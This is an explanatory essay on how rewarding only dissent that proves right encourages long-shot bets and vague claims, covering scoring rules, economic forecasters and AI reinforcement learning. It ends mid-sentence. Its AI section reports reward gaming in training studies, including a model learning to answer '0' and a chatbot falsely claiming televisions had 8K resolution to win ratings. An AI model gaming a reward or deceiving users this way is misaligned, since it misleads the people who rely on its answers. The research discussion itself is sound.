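# How rewarding only vindicated dissent encourages long-shot bets and vague claims

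## Paying dissent only when it proves right

A vindication reward goes to someone who disagrees with the consensus and turns out to be right. The consensus is the majority's view, or the probability the majority assigned, before the outcome. Someone who disagrees and turns out to be wrong loses little or nothing. Science already has an informal version of this reward. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for linking stomach ulcers to the bacterium *H. pylori*, a minority view at the time. In *Optimising collective accuracy among rational individuals in sequential decision-making with competition*, Mann (2022) gives them as an example and suggests that science could systematically pay more to people who prove correct when few others agreed with them.

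An agent (a person, an institution or an AI system) rewarded for dissent only when the dissent proves right has two easy ways to earn the reward without knowing anything the majority doesn't. It can make many unlikely claims and wait for one to come true, which is lottery-ticket contrarianism. Or it can word a claim so loosely that many different outcomes could later count as confirming it, which is strategic vagueness. Simple arithmetic explains both strategies and the standard remedies for them.

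### Why anyone would wait for the outcome

Dissent is hard to judge when it is voiced, because a crank and a pioneer can sound much the same. Waiting seems to sort them without anyone having to tell them apart in advance, since useful disagreement comes true and noise doesn't. Supporters of impact markets, in which funders pay for charitable projects after they have succeeded, argue that waiting saves work. In the discussion under *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, they say that a funder who expects one grantee in ten to succeed has a tenth of the work if it looks only at the successes.

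Groups may also get too little disagreement unless they reward it. In Mann's model, agents choose one after another between two options. Each agent sees the earlier choices and has a private hint that is right two times in three. If every correct choice earns the same reward, later agents copy earlier ones. The average agent is then right more often, but the majority is right less often, because everyone may copy a couple of early mistakes. Mann's solution is to shrink the reward for an option each time an agent picks it (by half, with hints of this accuracy). Copying is then no longer worthwhile, so agents go back to their private hints and the majority vote recovers its accuracy.

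Mann and Helbing (2016), in *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence*, simulated several ways of rewarding votes, including one very close to a pure vindication reward. In their simulations, an outcome depends on up to 10,000 separate factors. Each agent watches one factor and votes the way it points, and agents imitate whoever earns more. When every correct vote earned a fixed sum, nearly all agents ended up watching the single most important factor. When correct voters split a fixed pot, as in a market, agents spread over the most important tenth of the factors. The group was then right about 65% of the time at the largest size, compared with about 80% when agents were spread evenly over all the factors. Under the rule closest to a vindication reward, agents were paid for a correct vote only when fewer than half of the others were also correct, and group accuracy came close to 100%.

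Research on language models gives a similar reason to reward dissent. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by raising the probability of outputs that earn a higher reward, and when the right answers aren't available, some developers reward whichever answer the model gives most often. *TRUER* (2026) gives an example in which 18 of 32 sampled answers share a mistake and 10 are correct. Only the 18 earn the reward, so the next round of samples will probably contain more of the mistake. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that a small model trained this way learned to answer "0" to unrelated science problems, even after its own working had reached the correct result, because identical answers always agree with each other. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models benefit less from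 discussing a question when they withhold more of their disagreement, and that telling them not to hold back increased the benefit.

Rating advice in hindsight worked well in at least one training experiment. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise simulated shoppers. When the shoppers rated the advice on the spot, ratings climbed through training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. One chatbot learned to say that televisions had 8K resolution when none of them did. When the shoppers rated the advice after seeing a simulation of how the purchase turned out, real value rose along with satisfaction. But those ratings covered bad purchases as well as good ones, whereas a reward for vindicated dissent also relies on hindsight but ignores dissent that proves wrong.

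That omission matters because a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once it becomes a target, a problem known as Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities "tend to collapse" when people use them for control.

### The break-even probability

Suppose an agent believes that its dissent is right with probability $p$. It earns $R$ if the dissent proves right, loses $c$ if it proves wrong, and gets nothing for staying quiet. Its expected gain from speaking up is

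$$pR - (1-p)c$$

which is above zero when

$$p > \frac{c}{R+c}.$$

If the penalty for being wrong equals the reward for being right, the agent should speak only when it thinks it has a better than even chance of being right. If the penalty is a ninth of the reward, it should speak when it thinks that chance is above 10%. With no penalty ($c = 0$), the threshold is zero, and any claim that isn't impossible is worth making.

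*Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* describes the $c = 0$ case in charity funding. Investors hold certificates in a project and sell them to a later funder if the project does good. The certificates are worthless if the project does nothing, and equally worthless if it does terrible harm. In one commenter's example, a harmful-looking project has a 10% chance of turning out well, in which case its certificates would sell for $1 million. They are therefore worth $100,000 today, even if everyone agrees that the project is a bad idea on balance. Hindsight bias makes this worse, according to the post, because funders tend to overestimate how good a gamble was once it has paid off. Another commenter suggested requiring participants to deposit collateral that they would forfeit if the project proved harmful, which amounts to setting $c$ above zero.

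Mann and Helbing got good results from a reward that also has $c = 0$, but their agents can't exploit it. Each agent votes exactly once on each question and has to vote the way its factor points, so it can't make extra claims or vague ones. Real dissenters choose how often to speak and how to word their claims. Mann later warned that unless inaccurate predictions bring a penalty, or at least a lost reward, people will look for an opinion nobody else holds and state it, whether or not it's accurate.

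Raising $c$ can also suppress useful dissent. At $c = R$, a scientist who gives an unpopular hypothesis a 20% chance of being right will keep it to themselves, even though a 20% chance of overturning a field may be well worth hearing about. *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, a 2024 article in *PLOS Biology*, attributes part of scientists' reluctance to take risks to the fact that outsiders can't verify how much risk or effort went into a piece of research. Outsiders who could verify this might reward a brave failure, but without that information, a penalty for being wrong applies equally to brave and careless scientists.

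### A hundred long shots

Suppose two agents are rewarded when their dissent proves right and not penalized when it proves wrong. The careful one makes a single dissenting claim with a 60% chance of being right. The other makes 100 independent claims, each with a 3% chance of being right. The chance that all 100 fail is $0.97^{100}$, a little under 5%, so the second agent has about a 95% chance of at least one success, compared with 60% for the careful agent.

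The payments differ even more than those figures do. On average, the scattershot agent gets three claims right and 97 wrong, so it earns $3R$, while the careful agent earns $0.6R$. The scattershot agent's hit rate, the share of its claims that turn out correct, is 3%.

An observer who hears only about successes will hear about roughly 95 of every 100 scattershot agents and 60 of every 100 careful ones. A randomly chosen vindicated agent therefore has about a 61% chance of being scattershot, so in this set-up a vindicated bold claim is mild evidence that the claimant was guessing. An observer who prefers agents with several successes will do even worse and decide to listen next time to the ones with the 3% hit rate, because scattershot agents average about three successes each and careful ones can't have more than one.

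The scattershot agent doesn't need to hold a false belief. It may know that each claim has a 3% chance of being right, but it doesn't have to say so.

The chance of at least one success is high partly because the claims are independent. If all 100 claims depend on a single event, such as one market crash, that chance drops to 3%. The average number of successes is still three, so an agent paid for each success can expect the same total either way. An agent that wants to be famous for having been right once does better with independent claims.

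In this example, a small penalty is enough to deter claims with a 3% chance of being right. They lose money on average once $c$ exceeds about 3.1% of $R$, and the careful claim becomes the better strategy slightly earlier, at around 2.5%. The agent can still switch to claims with a 5% chance. A penalty sets a minimum probability for a claim to be profitable, but it does nothing to make the agent reveal how likely a claim is to be right. Someone must also record failed claims, because otherwise $c$ is zero in practice, whatever the official penalty.

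### Three readings of one claim

Suppose an analyst predicts "serious instability in the region" within a year. This could mean a coup in one country, a currency collapse in a second or a border war in a third. Say each has a 15% chance and they are independent. If the analyst had to pick a meaning beforehand, the claim would have a 15% chance of coming true. If the analyst can pick afterwards, it fails only when all three fail:

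$$1 - 0.85^3 \approx 0.39.$$

So being able to choose a reading later raises the claim's chance of counting as correct from 15% to 39%, even though the analyst has learned nothing more about the region. With ten such readings, the chance would be 80%.

Penalties don't help with this, and can make it worse. If $c$ is a quarter of $R$, the threshold is 20%. The precise claim, at 15%, now loses money on average, while the vague one still makes a profit. This gives an analyst who would otherwise have said "a coup by December" a reason to say "instability".

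### Scoring the probability

A fine on wrong claims treats every claim as a plain yes or no. The alternative is to ask for a probability and score it. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that weather forecasters often found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to predict the weather, and proposed a score that would give them no reason to tailor their forecasts to the scoring.

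The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability $q$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

$$(q - y)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. (Brier's original version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the score.) The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is $\ln q$ if the event occurs and $\ln(1-q)$ if it doesn't. Higher scores are better, zero is perfect, and a forecaster who is certain and wrong scores minus infinity.

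Both are proper scoring rules. In the definition that Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give, a rule is proper if a forecaster can't expect a better score from any report than from its real belief, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier case takes one line. A forecaster who believes $p$ and reports $q$ expects

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

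The second term doesn't depend on the report. The first is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise, so honest reporting is the only optimal strategy.

Under the Brier score, the scattershot agent gets an average of 0.97, close to the worst possible, if it announces each of its 3% claims as a certainty. If it says 3%, it gets about 0.03. Brier remarked that a forecaster who tries to win with unjustified certainties is "fooling nobody but himself". The scientist with the 20% hypothesis can still put it forward, provided it is labelled as a long shot. If everyone else puts the chance at 2%, reporting 20% brings a score of 0.64 when the hypothesis proves right, against 0.96 for repeating the consensus, and adds only about 0.04 to the score when it proves wrong.

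Recorded probabilities can also be checked for calibration, which is how closely they match observed frequencies. Events a forecaster calls 70% likely should happen 70% of the time. Brier checked 85 rain forecasts this way and found that when forecasters had given rain an 80 to 100% chance, it rained about half the time.

Proper scores can mislead when they are used to compare dissenters who answer different questions. An honest scattershot agent averages 0.03, while an honest careful agent expects 0.24 on its one 60% claim. The careful agent looks much worse only because it took on a harder question. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores across sets of events that happen at different rates. Agents need to answer the same questions, or each needs to be measured against the consensus on the questions it did answer.

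The payment also has to rise by the same amount for each additional point of score. MacKay points out that a bonus for passing a threshold or a prize for first place removes the incentive to forecast honestly. A forecaster in third place near the end of a football tournament, who believes that Brazil has a 55% chance of winning, does better to report 100%. Scores that miss the prize all pay nothing, so the forecaster has the same incentive to gamble as under a reward for vindicated dissent, even if the scoring rule is proper. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (2015) describes this incentive among professional forecasters when the most accurate one gets most of the public's attention. Scoring only the events that occurred has a similar effect, since the best report is then always 100%.

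### Fixing the claim and the test

No scoring formula solves the problem of the three readings. If the analyst can choose a meaning afterwards, the honest probability to report is 39%, but readers who took the claim to mean a coup will think it should have been 15%. The solution is to set resolution criteria, the written rules and sources that decide whether a claim came true. Replacing "serious instability" with "a change of government by force before 31 December, according to two named news agencies" brings the probability back to 15%.

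Written criteria are of little use if they are written after the event. Precommitment means recording the claim, its deadline and its test before the outcome is known. The record also has to include every claim. Otherwise, an agent could record 100 predictions in 100 places, later produce one that came true, and hide the 97 or so that failed. The observer still couldn't tell whether the agent was skilled or lucky. A complete list exposes this strategy, and the scoring rule then removes the incentive to use it. Precommitment alone doesn't prevent vagueness, because an agent can record a vague claim in advance.

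MacKay was leading a departmental forecasting tournament with a few matches left and, to protect the lead, switched to more cautious probabilities than the calculations gave. MacKay then noticed that these were almost exactly the bookmakers' odds, which the head of department, in second place, had been submitting all along. MacKay concluded that players need to submit all their forecasts before the first match, because even a proper score stops encouraging honest forecasts once players can see the standings.

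### What AI training experiments cover

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained an AI agent specifically on dissent that was later vindicated. The closest is *MADA-RL* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026), which trained small language models as "generators", which answer maths problems, and as "critics", which see the generators' answers and then give their own. A critic's training signal is its own reward minus a figure for how many generators were right. Leaving aside a small adjustment for length, a critic that is right when every generator is wrong gets +2. A critic that agrees with generators who are all right gets 0, and one that wrongly departs from them gets −2. In the terms used above, $R$ and $c$ are equal. If either the generators or the critic must be right, the critic gains on average from dissenting only when it is more than 50% likely to be right,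 which is the correct threshold. The method raised average accuracy on five maths benchmarks from 39.9% to 41.9%. This is decent evidence that training can reward correcting a majority without encouraging long-shot bets, but the problems have known answers, so it doesn't cover the more dangerous case where dissent is judged later and the result is open to interpretation.

Other papers also stop short of rewarding dissent only when it proves right. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) penalizes unusual minority answers less than ordinary ones to preserve some variety, but it ranks every majority answer above every minority one and does not reward disagreement itself. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained forecasting models on how events turned out and compared them with market prices only afterwards. In simulated betting on 1,265 questions,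 the trained models made money almost entirely on those the market priced between 40% and 60%, so the profitable disagreements were not long shots. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) instead trained a model towards market prices, on the grounds that single outcomes are too noisy to learn from. That noise would also be a problem for rewarding vindicated dissent, since a lucky guess would be rewarded as much as a real insight.

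The evidence on how such a reward would affect an AI agent is therefore indirect. It consists of the arithmetic, the behaviour of people and institutions under similar payments, and models trained on rewards that resemble this one in some respects. The arithmetic carries over fairly directly, because training can favour the better-paid answer without the model reasoning about payoffs. If agreeing with the consensus earns nothing, and a dissent that is right 3% of the time earns a reward when it is, reinforcement learning will tend to favour the dissent, even though the consensus is right the other 97% of the time. And if one answer can contain many claims, with a reward for each that comes true, longer lists will earn more.

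## Economic forecasters who called an extreme event

Professional economic forecasters regularly publish numbers for growth, inflation and interest rates, and surveys average those numbers into a consensus, so their misses are on record along with their hits. Nobody rewards them only for vindicated dissent, but fame can have much the same effect. In 2006 the economist Nouriel Roubini told an audience at the International Monetary Fund that the United States faced a housing bust and a nasty recession. Keohane (2011), in *That guy who called the big one?*, describes how Roubini went from madman to prophet within a year and was soon advising heads of state. Keohane also lists some of his later predictions. In January 2009 Roubini expected oil to stay below $40 all year, but it ended the year near $80. In March 2009 he expected the S&P 500 share index to fall below 600 that year, but it closed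 above 1,115.

A journalist chose those misses, so they provide little evidence about Roubini's whole record. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) asked more generally whether people who correctly predict an extreme event are better forecasters than their colleagues. They concluded that such a success may be a sign of poor judgement.

### Why a bold hit can be a bad sign

Denrell and Fang start with a formal model in which a forecaster who takes all the available information into account seldom predicts extreme outcomes, because they are rare. *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, a summary from Fang's business school, NYU Stern, explains that forecasters who overreact to signals predict them more often. These forecasters are therefore more likely to have predicted the extreme event that happens.

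A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose outcomes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each forecaster sees a signal equal to the outcome plus noise of the same variance. A careful forecaster reports half the signal, which is the best forecast because on average the other half is noise. An overreacting forecaster reports the whole signal and has twice the average squared error. An outcome counts as extreme if it is above 2, which happens about 2.3% of the time. When it happens, the overreacting forecaster has predicted a number above 2 in about 64% of cases, and the careful one in about 6%. If the two types are equally common, a forecaster who called the extreme event has about a 91% chance of being the overreacting type.

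In this example, making an extreme prediction lowers a forecaster's credibility more than being right restores it. Before the outcome is known, a forecaster who has made an extreme prediction has a 97% chance of being the overreacting type. If the prediction comes true, that falls to 91%, because careful forecasters' extreme predictions come true 61% of the time and overreacting forecasters' only 18%. An observer who tracks every extreme prediction should think slightly better of a forecaster whose prediction came true, but should still prefer a forecaster picked at random.

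The overreacting forecaster believes their own predictions, unlike the scattershot agent in the earlier arithmetic, which knew that its claims were long shots. In NYU Stern's *Prof. Christina Fang's research on the prediction of extreme events is mentioned*, Fang says that people who make bold predictions "tend to overestimate how likely extreme events are". A vindication reward would therefore tend to go to people with poor judgement even if nobody changed their behaviour to earn it.

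Denrell and Fang checked the model against the *Wall Street Journal*'s Survey of Economic Forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005, which asked roughly 50 economists for predictions every six months. An outcome counted as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average prediction, and an economist got credit for predicting it if their forecast was also more than 20% away from the average. According to a post on the trading blog Daily Speculations, the correlation between this measure and an economist's average error was 0.53, so economists who predicted more extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall. In a 2013 interview, *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell reports that the analyst who predicted the most extreme outcomes, six, had the worst overall record. That analyst's forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. The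 economists who stayed closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate.

One economist in the survey, Sung Won Sohn, visited a company that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. Sohn concluded that people must have money to spend and raised his forecasts for growth and inflation in 2005, while others expected both to weaken. He was right and finished first, after coming 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous rankings.

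Two laboratory experiments gave results consistent with the model. Denrell says that participants who made wild but successful bets were remembered for their hits, although they were the worst predictors on average.

The field data are much more limited than the theory. They come from seven half-yearly surveys over three years, and the post on Daily Speculations asks why Denrell and Fang used such a short, old period and whether they chose it selectively. The period also contains no crash. If the average inflation forecast is 2%, an outcome of 2.5% counts as extreme, so the study mostly covers moderate surprises. It can't show whether the economists who foresaw the 2008 crash had poor judgement.

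The same post objects that the correlation is partly automatic, because anyone who often departs from the average forecast will have both bold hits and large errors. That is true, but it is also the mechanism Denrell and Fang describe. The more serious limitation is that the correlation doesn't compare economists who made equally many bold predictions, so it can't show that a hit counts against an economist once an observer knows how many bold predictions that economist has made. In the invented example, a hit then counts slightly in the economist's favor.

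Another reader of the blog, Rudolf Hauser, raises the problem of timing in a comment on Daily Speculations. Someone who predicts a financial collapse for good reasons, but two years early, looks wrong for two years. A client who followed the advice might have had a couple of poor years and then avoided the collapse.

*A normative theory of luck* describes earlier models, from 1977 and 1991, that make weaker claims than Denrell and Fang's. In those models, expected ability levels off among top performers, either because everyone who got that far is highly skilled or because the winners took excessive risks. Following the top performer instead of the runner-up therefore makes little difference. Denrell and Fang's stronger claim holds only if people differ in judgement and those with worse judgement make more extreme predictions.

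### Why forecasters deviate or conform

Denrell says that he and Fang used the *Wall Street Journal* survey because its forecasters had no incentive to make optimistic predictions. Mitchell and Pearce (2004) studied the same panel in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, drawing on research suggesting that professional forecasters may have reasons to be more extreme than if only accuracy mattered. If so, some of the bold forecasts in the survey were deliberate.

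*Rational Bias In Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models forecasters who serve two kinds of client. Some clients follow forecasters closely and care about accuracy over time, while others need a forecast only occasionally and go to whoever did best last time. A forecaster's pay therefore depends partly on accuracy and partly on the publicity from having been right.

Suppose 100 forecasters agree that there is a 60% chance of 2% growth, a 30% chance of 3% growth and a 10% chance of a recession. They care only about publicity, which is split equally among those who predict the right outcome. If all of them predict 2%, each has a 60% chance of getting a hundredth of the publicity. A forecaster who switches to predicting a recession has a 10% chance of getting all of it, so their expected share is almost 17 times as large. Others will switch too, until 60 forecasters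 predict 2%, 30 predict 3% and 10 predict a recession. Each forecaster's expected share is then a hundredth, whichever outcome they predict, so nobody gains by switching.

In Laster and colleagues' model, forecasters with identical beliefs spread out until their forecasts match the probabilities they all believe in. If 100 economists all thought a recession had a 10% chance, ten of them would predict it. If the recession came, those ten would have been right without knowing anything the other 90 didn't. Unlike Denrell and Fang's bold forecasters, they wouldn't have needed to overreact to anything.

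Bennett, Geoum and Laster tested the model on 20 years of growth forecasts from Blue Chip Economic Indicators, a survey of professional forecasters. In the Federal Reserve Bank of New York version of their paper, *Rational bias in macroeconomic forecasts*, the consensus was more accurate than virtually every individual forecaster, yet many regularly departed from it. Forecasters at banks and industrial corporations, where accuracy should matter most, stayed closest to the consensus. This fits the model, though forecasters who enjoy attention may also choose jobs that offer it.

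Concern for reputation can also lead people to copy others. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990), managers copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information because they worry about how the labour market will judge them. Copying doesn't help the company, but it can be rational for the manager's career. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, identifies the key assumption that able managers see parts of the same truth, while less able ones see unrelated noise. Agreement is therefore a sign of ability, and managers who fail together share the blame.

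To see how much this matters, suppose half of all managers are able. Able managers all receive the same signal, which is right 80% of the time, and the others effectively toss a coin. A first manager makes a decision and then a second one does. An employer sees both decisions and the outcome, and assumes that each manager followed their own signal. The employer's estimate of the chance that the second manager is able is then:

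| Second manager's decision | Proved right | Proved wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the first manager's | 65% | 46% |
| Different from the first manager's | 53% | 13% |

A manager gets less credit for being right alone than for being right along with others, and being wrong alone badly damages their reputation. Dissenting therefore protects the second manager's reputation only if they think there is at least an 88% chance that the first manager is wrong. When their own signal contradicts the first manager's decision, they put that chance at 50%, so they copy the decision and their information is lost. If only vindicated dissent were rewarded, the threshold would be zero.

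In this situation, a bonus for being the only one who is right could help. The manager with a 50% belief would speak up only if the bonus were worth at least 44 percentage points of reputation. But forecasters with little reputation to lose could earn the same bonus by guessing.

*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) finds that when forecasters compete in a contest where only the winner gets a prize, their forecasts differ from one another too much. Forecasters who instead want the market to think they are well informed move their forecasts towards what everyone believed beforehand, if the market expects honest forecasts.

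The earlier example with the noisy signal shows why. An honest forecaster reports half the signal, so the market doubles the forecast to infer the signal. A forecaster looks well informed if the inferred signal turns out to be close to the outcome. But the forecaster expects the outcome to be only half the signal, so they want the market to think the signal was half as large as it was. They therefore report a quarter of the signal instead of half.

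Once the market understands this, it stops taking exact numbers at face value. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's equilibrium, forecasts are no longer biased towards prior beliefs, but they become imprecise. So concern for reputation can make forecasts vaguer even when forecasters aren't trying to leave themselves room to reinterpret them later.

Forecasters therefore tend to deviate when attention goes to whoever was right last time and clients forget misses. They tend to conform when an employer watches every decision and treats agreement as a sign of competence. In the model in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, people with a strong reputation copy others less because they trust their own information more and a bad outcome harms them less. A famous hit may therefore encourage further dissent, whether or not it reflected skill. Keohane similarly argues that one accurate prediction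 can make forecasters overconfident, leading to bolder and bolder predictions and more errors.

### Forecasters judged only after a crisis

The public often pays attention to forecasts only after something dramatic has happened. If forecasters expect the public to judge them only after disasters, their safest strategy is always to predict one. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) describes the prosecutions that followed the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. A court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official.

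A proper scoring rule, under which honest reporting gives the best expected score, doesn't solve this problem if people apply it only to the dramatic cases. Lerch and colleagues explain why with a theorem that Gneiting and Ranjan proved in 2011. Let $g(y)$ be the density that describes a forecaster's real beliefs about the outcome $y$, let $f$ be the density the forecaster reports, and let $S(f,y)$ be a proper score for which lower is better. Now multiply the score by a weight $w(y)$ that depends on what happened. The forecaster's expected score is

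$$\int w(y)\,S(f,y)\,g(y)\,dy = W\int S(f,y)\,h(y)\,dy,$$

where

$$h(y)=\frac{w(y)\,g(y)}{W} \quad\text{and}\quad W=\int w(z)\,g(z)\,dz.$$

$W$ doesn't depend on the report, so the forecaster can ignore it. The rest is the ordinary expected score of someone whose beliefs are $h$. Because $S$ is proper, the forecaster does best by reporting $h$ instead of their real beliefs, $g$. To get $h$, they multiply $g$ by the weight and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. The two reports are the same only if the weight is constant across all the outcomes the forecaster considers possible.

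Take a forecaster who believes that there is a 5% chance of a crash this year. If the public scores only crash years, the weight is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and the best report is

$$\frac{1\times 0.05}{1\times 0.05+0\times 0.95}=100\%.$$

If only crash years are scored, a forecaster who says 5% receives a Brier penalty of about 0.90 whenever a crash happens, while one who says 100% is never penalized. Giving some weight to quiet years reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. For a forecaster who believes the chance of a crash is 5%, the best report is about 34% if a crash year counts ten times as much as a quiet one, and 50% if it counts 19 times as much.

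Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities for a full range of outcomes but is scored only when a recession happens. The report with the best expected score keeps the forecaster's true relative probabilities for recessions of different depths, so it honestly describes how deep they think a recession would be. But readers can't learn from it how likely a recession is.

Lerch and colleagues also demonstrate the problem in simulations. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part, which accounts for a third of the variance, and an unpredictable part. A "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part. An "unconditional" forecaster knows only the long-run average. An "extremist" knows as much as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 to every forecast, which is two and a half standard deviations of the outcome. Over 10,000 simulated cases, the mean squared errors were:

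| Forecaster | All cases | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best among the extreme cases. Outcomes in the highest 5% average about 2.1, while the perfect forecaster's predictions for those cases average about 0.7 and the extremist's about 3.2, so the extremist is a little closer. Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal when the forecasters gave probabilities instead of single numbers. The reversal disappeared when the predictable part of the outcome was large enough. The danger of favoring the extremist is therefore greatest in fields such as economics and seismology, where even the best forecasters know little.

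Lerch and colleagues then tested four statistical models on US growth and inflation from early 1985 to mid-2011. Across all quarters, a model that lets both the economy's behaviour and its volatility change over time did best. They then scored only the most extreme 10% or so of quarters, with very low growth or high inflation. For growth, a simpler model with constant volatility looked best on every measure. For inflation, a model that had ranked last or second to last across all quarters did best on three of four measures. All four models also appeared to predict inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter, which makes little sense. Each of these comparisons used only about ten quarters, so chance may explain some of the changes in ranking. Anyone who judges forecasters only on crises has to rely on equally few cases.

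### Emphasizing extremes without encouraging exaggeration

People may still have good reason to care more about crashes than about small fluctuations. Lerch and colleagues discuss scores that allow for this and remain proper. The easiest to follow starts from the continuous ranked probability score. For any threshold $z$, a forecast implies a probability $F(z)$ that the outcome will be $z$ or lower. The Brier score can grade that probability, and the continuous ranked probability score adds up the grades for every threshold. The threshold-weighted version gives some thresholds more weight than others:

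$$\int w(z)\,\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz.$$

The term $\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}$ is 1 if the outcome was $z$ or lower and 0 otherwise. The weight depends on the threshold, not on the outcome. An economist who cares about recessions can give all the weight to thresholds below zero growth. The score then depends on the probability the forecaster gave to a recession of each depth in every quarter, including quiet ones. The Brier score at each threshold is proper, so the weighted total is too.

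For the forecaster with the 5% belief, this amounts to an ordinary Brier score on "crash or no crash", applied every year, so reporting 5% is again the best choice. In the simulations, giving weight to thresholds above 1.64 returned the perfect forecaster to first place, with a score of 0.018 compared with 0.575 for the extremist. In the US data, the model that had done best across all quarters again came first in most comparisons.

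These scores also have weaknesses. If the weight is zero outside the extreme region, two forecasts that differ only outside that region get the same score. The scores also weren't consistently better than ordinary proper scores at telling good forecasts from bad ones, even in simulations that Lerch and colleagues designed to favour them. And if no extreme event occurs during the test, the best score goes to whoever gave extreme events the lowest probability. An organisation that based promotions on such a score through a long calm period would promote the people who were most dismissive of the danger.

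### When a 3% warning is worth raising

None of this means that people should keep quiet about unlikely dangers. A warning that has a 3% chance of being right will be wrong 97 times in 100, and it can still be well worth acting on. If checking costs $C$ and would prevent a harm of size $L$, a warning with probability $p$ is worth checking when

$$pL > C.$$

If a warning has a 3% chance of being right, checking it is worthwhile only if the check costs less than 3% of the harm it would avoid. A $10,000 inspection that could prevent a $1 million loss is worthwhile, since the expected saving is $30,000. If the inspection would catch the problem only half the time, the expected saving is $15,000, which is still more than the inspection costs.

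A low hit rate is a poor reason to dismiss someone who gives warnings. *Short term prediction of extreme returns based on the recurrence interval analysis* (2016) judges predictions of extreme market movements by two other measures: recall, the share of extreme events that the warnings caught, and the false alarm rate, the share of ordinary periods that brought a false alarm. Investors choose a weight $\theta$, between 0 and 1, for missed events, and false alarms get the remaining $1 - \theta$. The warnings are useful if following them leads to a smaller weighted loss than ignoring them.

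Suppose a method catches 60% of crashes and raises a false alarm in 20% of ordinary periods. An investor who cares equally about both errors has a loss of $0.5\times0.4+0.5\times0.2=0.3$ with the warnings and 0.5 without them, so the warnings help. An investor who gives missed crashes a weight of 0.2 has a loss of 0.24 with the warnings and 0.2 without them, so that investor is better off ignoring them. If crashes happen in 5% of periods, only about 14% of the warnings will be right, but neither investor could decide whether to use the warnings from that figure alone.

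Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, has long argued that the size of the payoff matters more than how often someone is right. A trader might pay $1 a month for a contract that has a 3% chance of paying $50. The trader loses money in 97 months out of 100, which is a poor hit rate, but still makes an average profit of 50 cents a month. Denrell grants that Taleb's philosophy seems coherent and thoughtful, but raises the possibility that "we all have been seduced by a few hits of his".

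The trader loses $1 every month the bet is wrong, and the account balance includes all those losses. A vindication reward leaves them out, so a pundit who predicts a crash every month pays nothing for being wrong. Taleb's argument shows that a rational person can be wrong most of the time, but it doesn't justify ignoring the misses when deciding how much to reward that person.

It also doesn't justify hiding the probability. Someone who believes there is a 3% risk can say so, and listeners need that number to decide what to do. A company that should act on any risk above 1% will act, while one whose checks are expensive enough to require a 10% risk will not. If the claimant says "a crash is coming", both may act, and the second will waste its money. Stating probabilities with dates also answers much of Hauser's objection about timing. A forecaster who expects a collapse but doesn't know when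 can give it a 10% chance in each of the next five years, or about 41% over the whole period. Two years without a collapse then do little damage to the forecaster's record.

Rewarding people for getting small probabilities right remains difficult. Suppose a disaster has a 3% chance of happening each year, and one forecaster says 3% while another says 1%. Under the Brier score, the first does slightly worse in every quiet year, but a single disaster makes up for 49 quiet years. There is a 54% chance that no disaster will happen in 20 years, in which case the forecaster who was right about the risk will have the worse score. Combining many warnings helps, but it would take more than 1,100 independent ones before the expected difference between the two forecasters' scores was twice as large as the typical variation from luck.

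## Pundits, intelligence analysts and a futurist with claims too loose to score

In March 1951 US intelligence agencies published a joint estimate of whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia, whose communist government had broken with Moscow three years earlier. They concluded that an attack in 1951 "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials behind the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he said he personally put them at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, whose staff had thought the phrase meant an attack was much less likely. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed to the wording what odds they had meant. One said about 20%, another 80%, and the rest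 somewhere in between.

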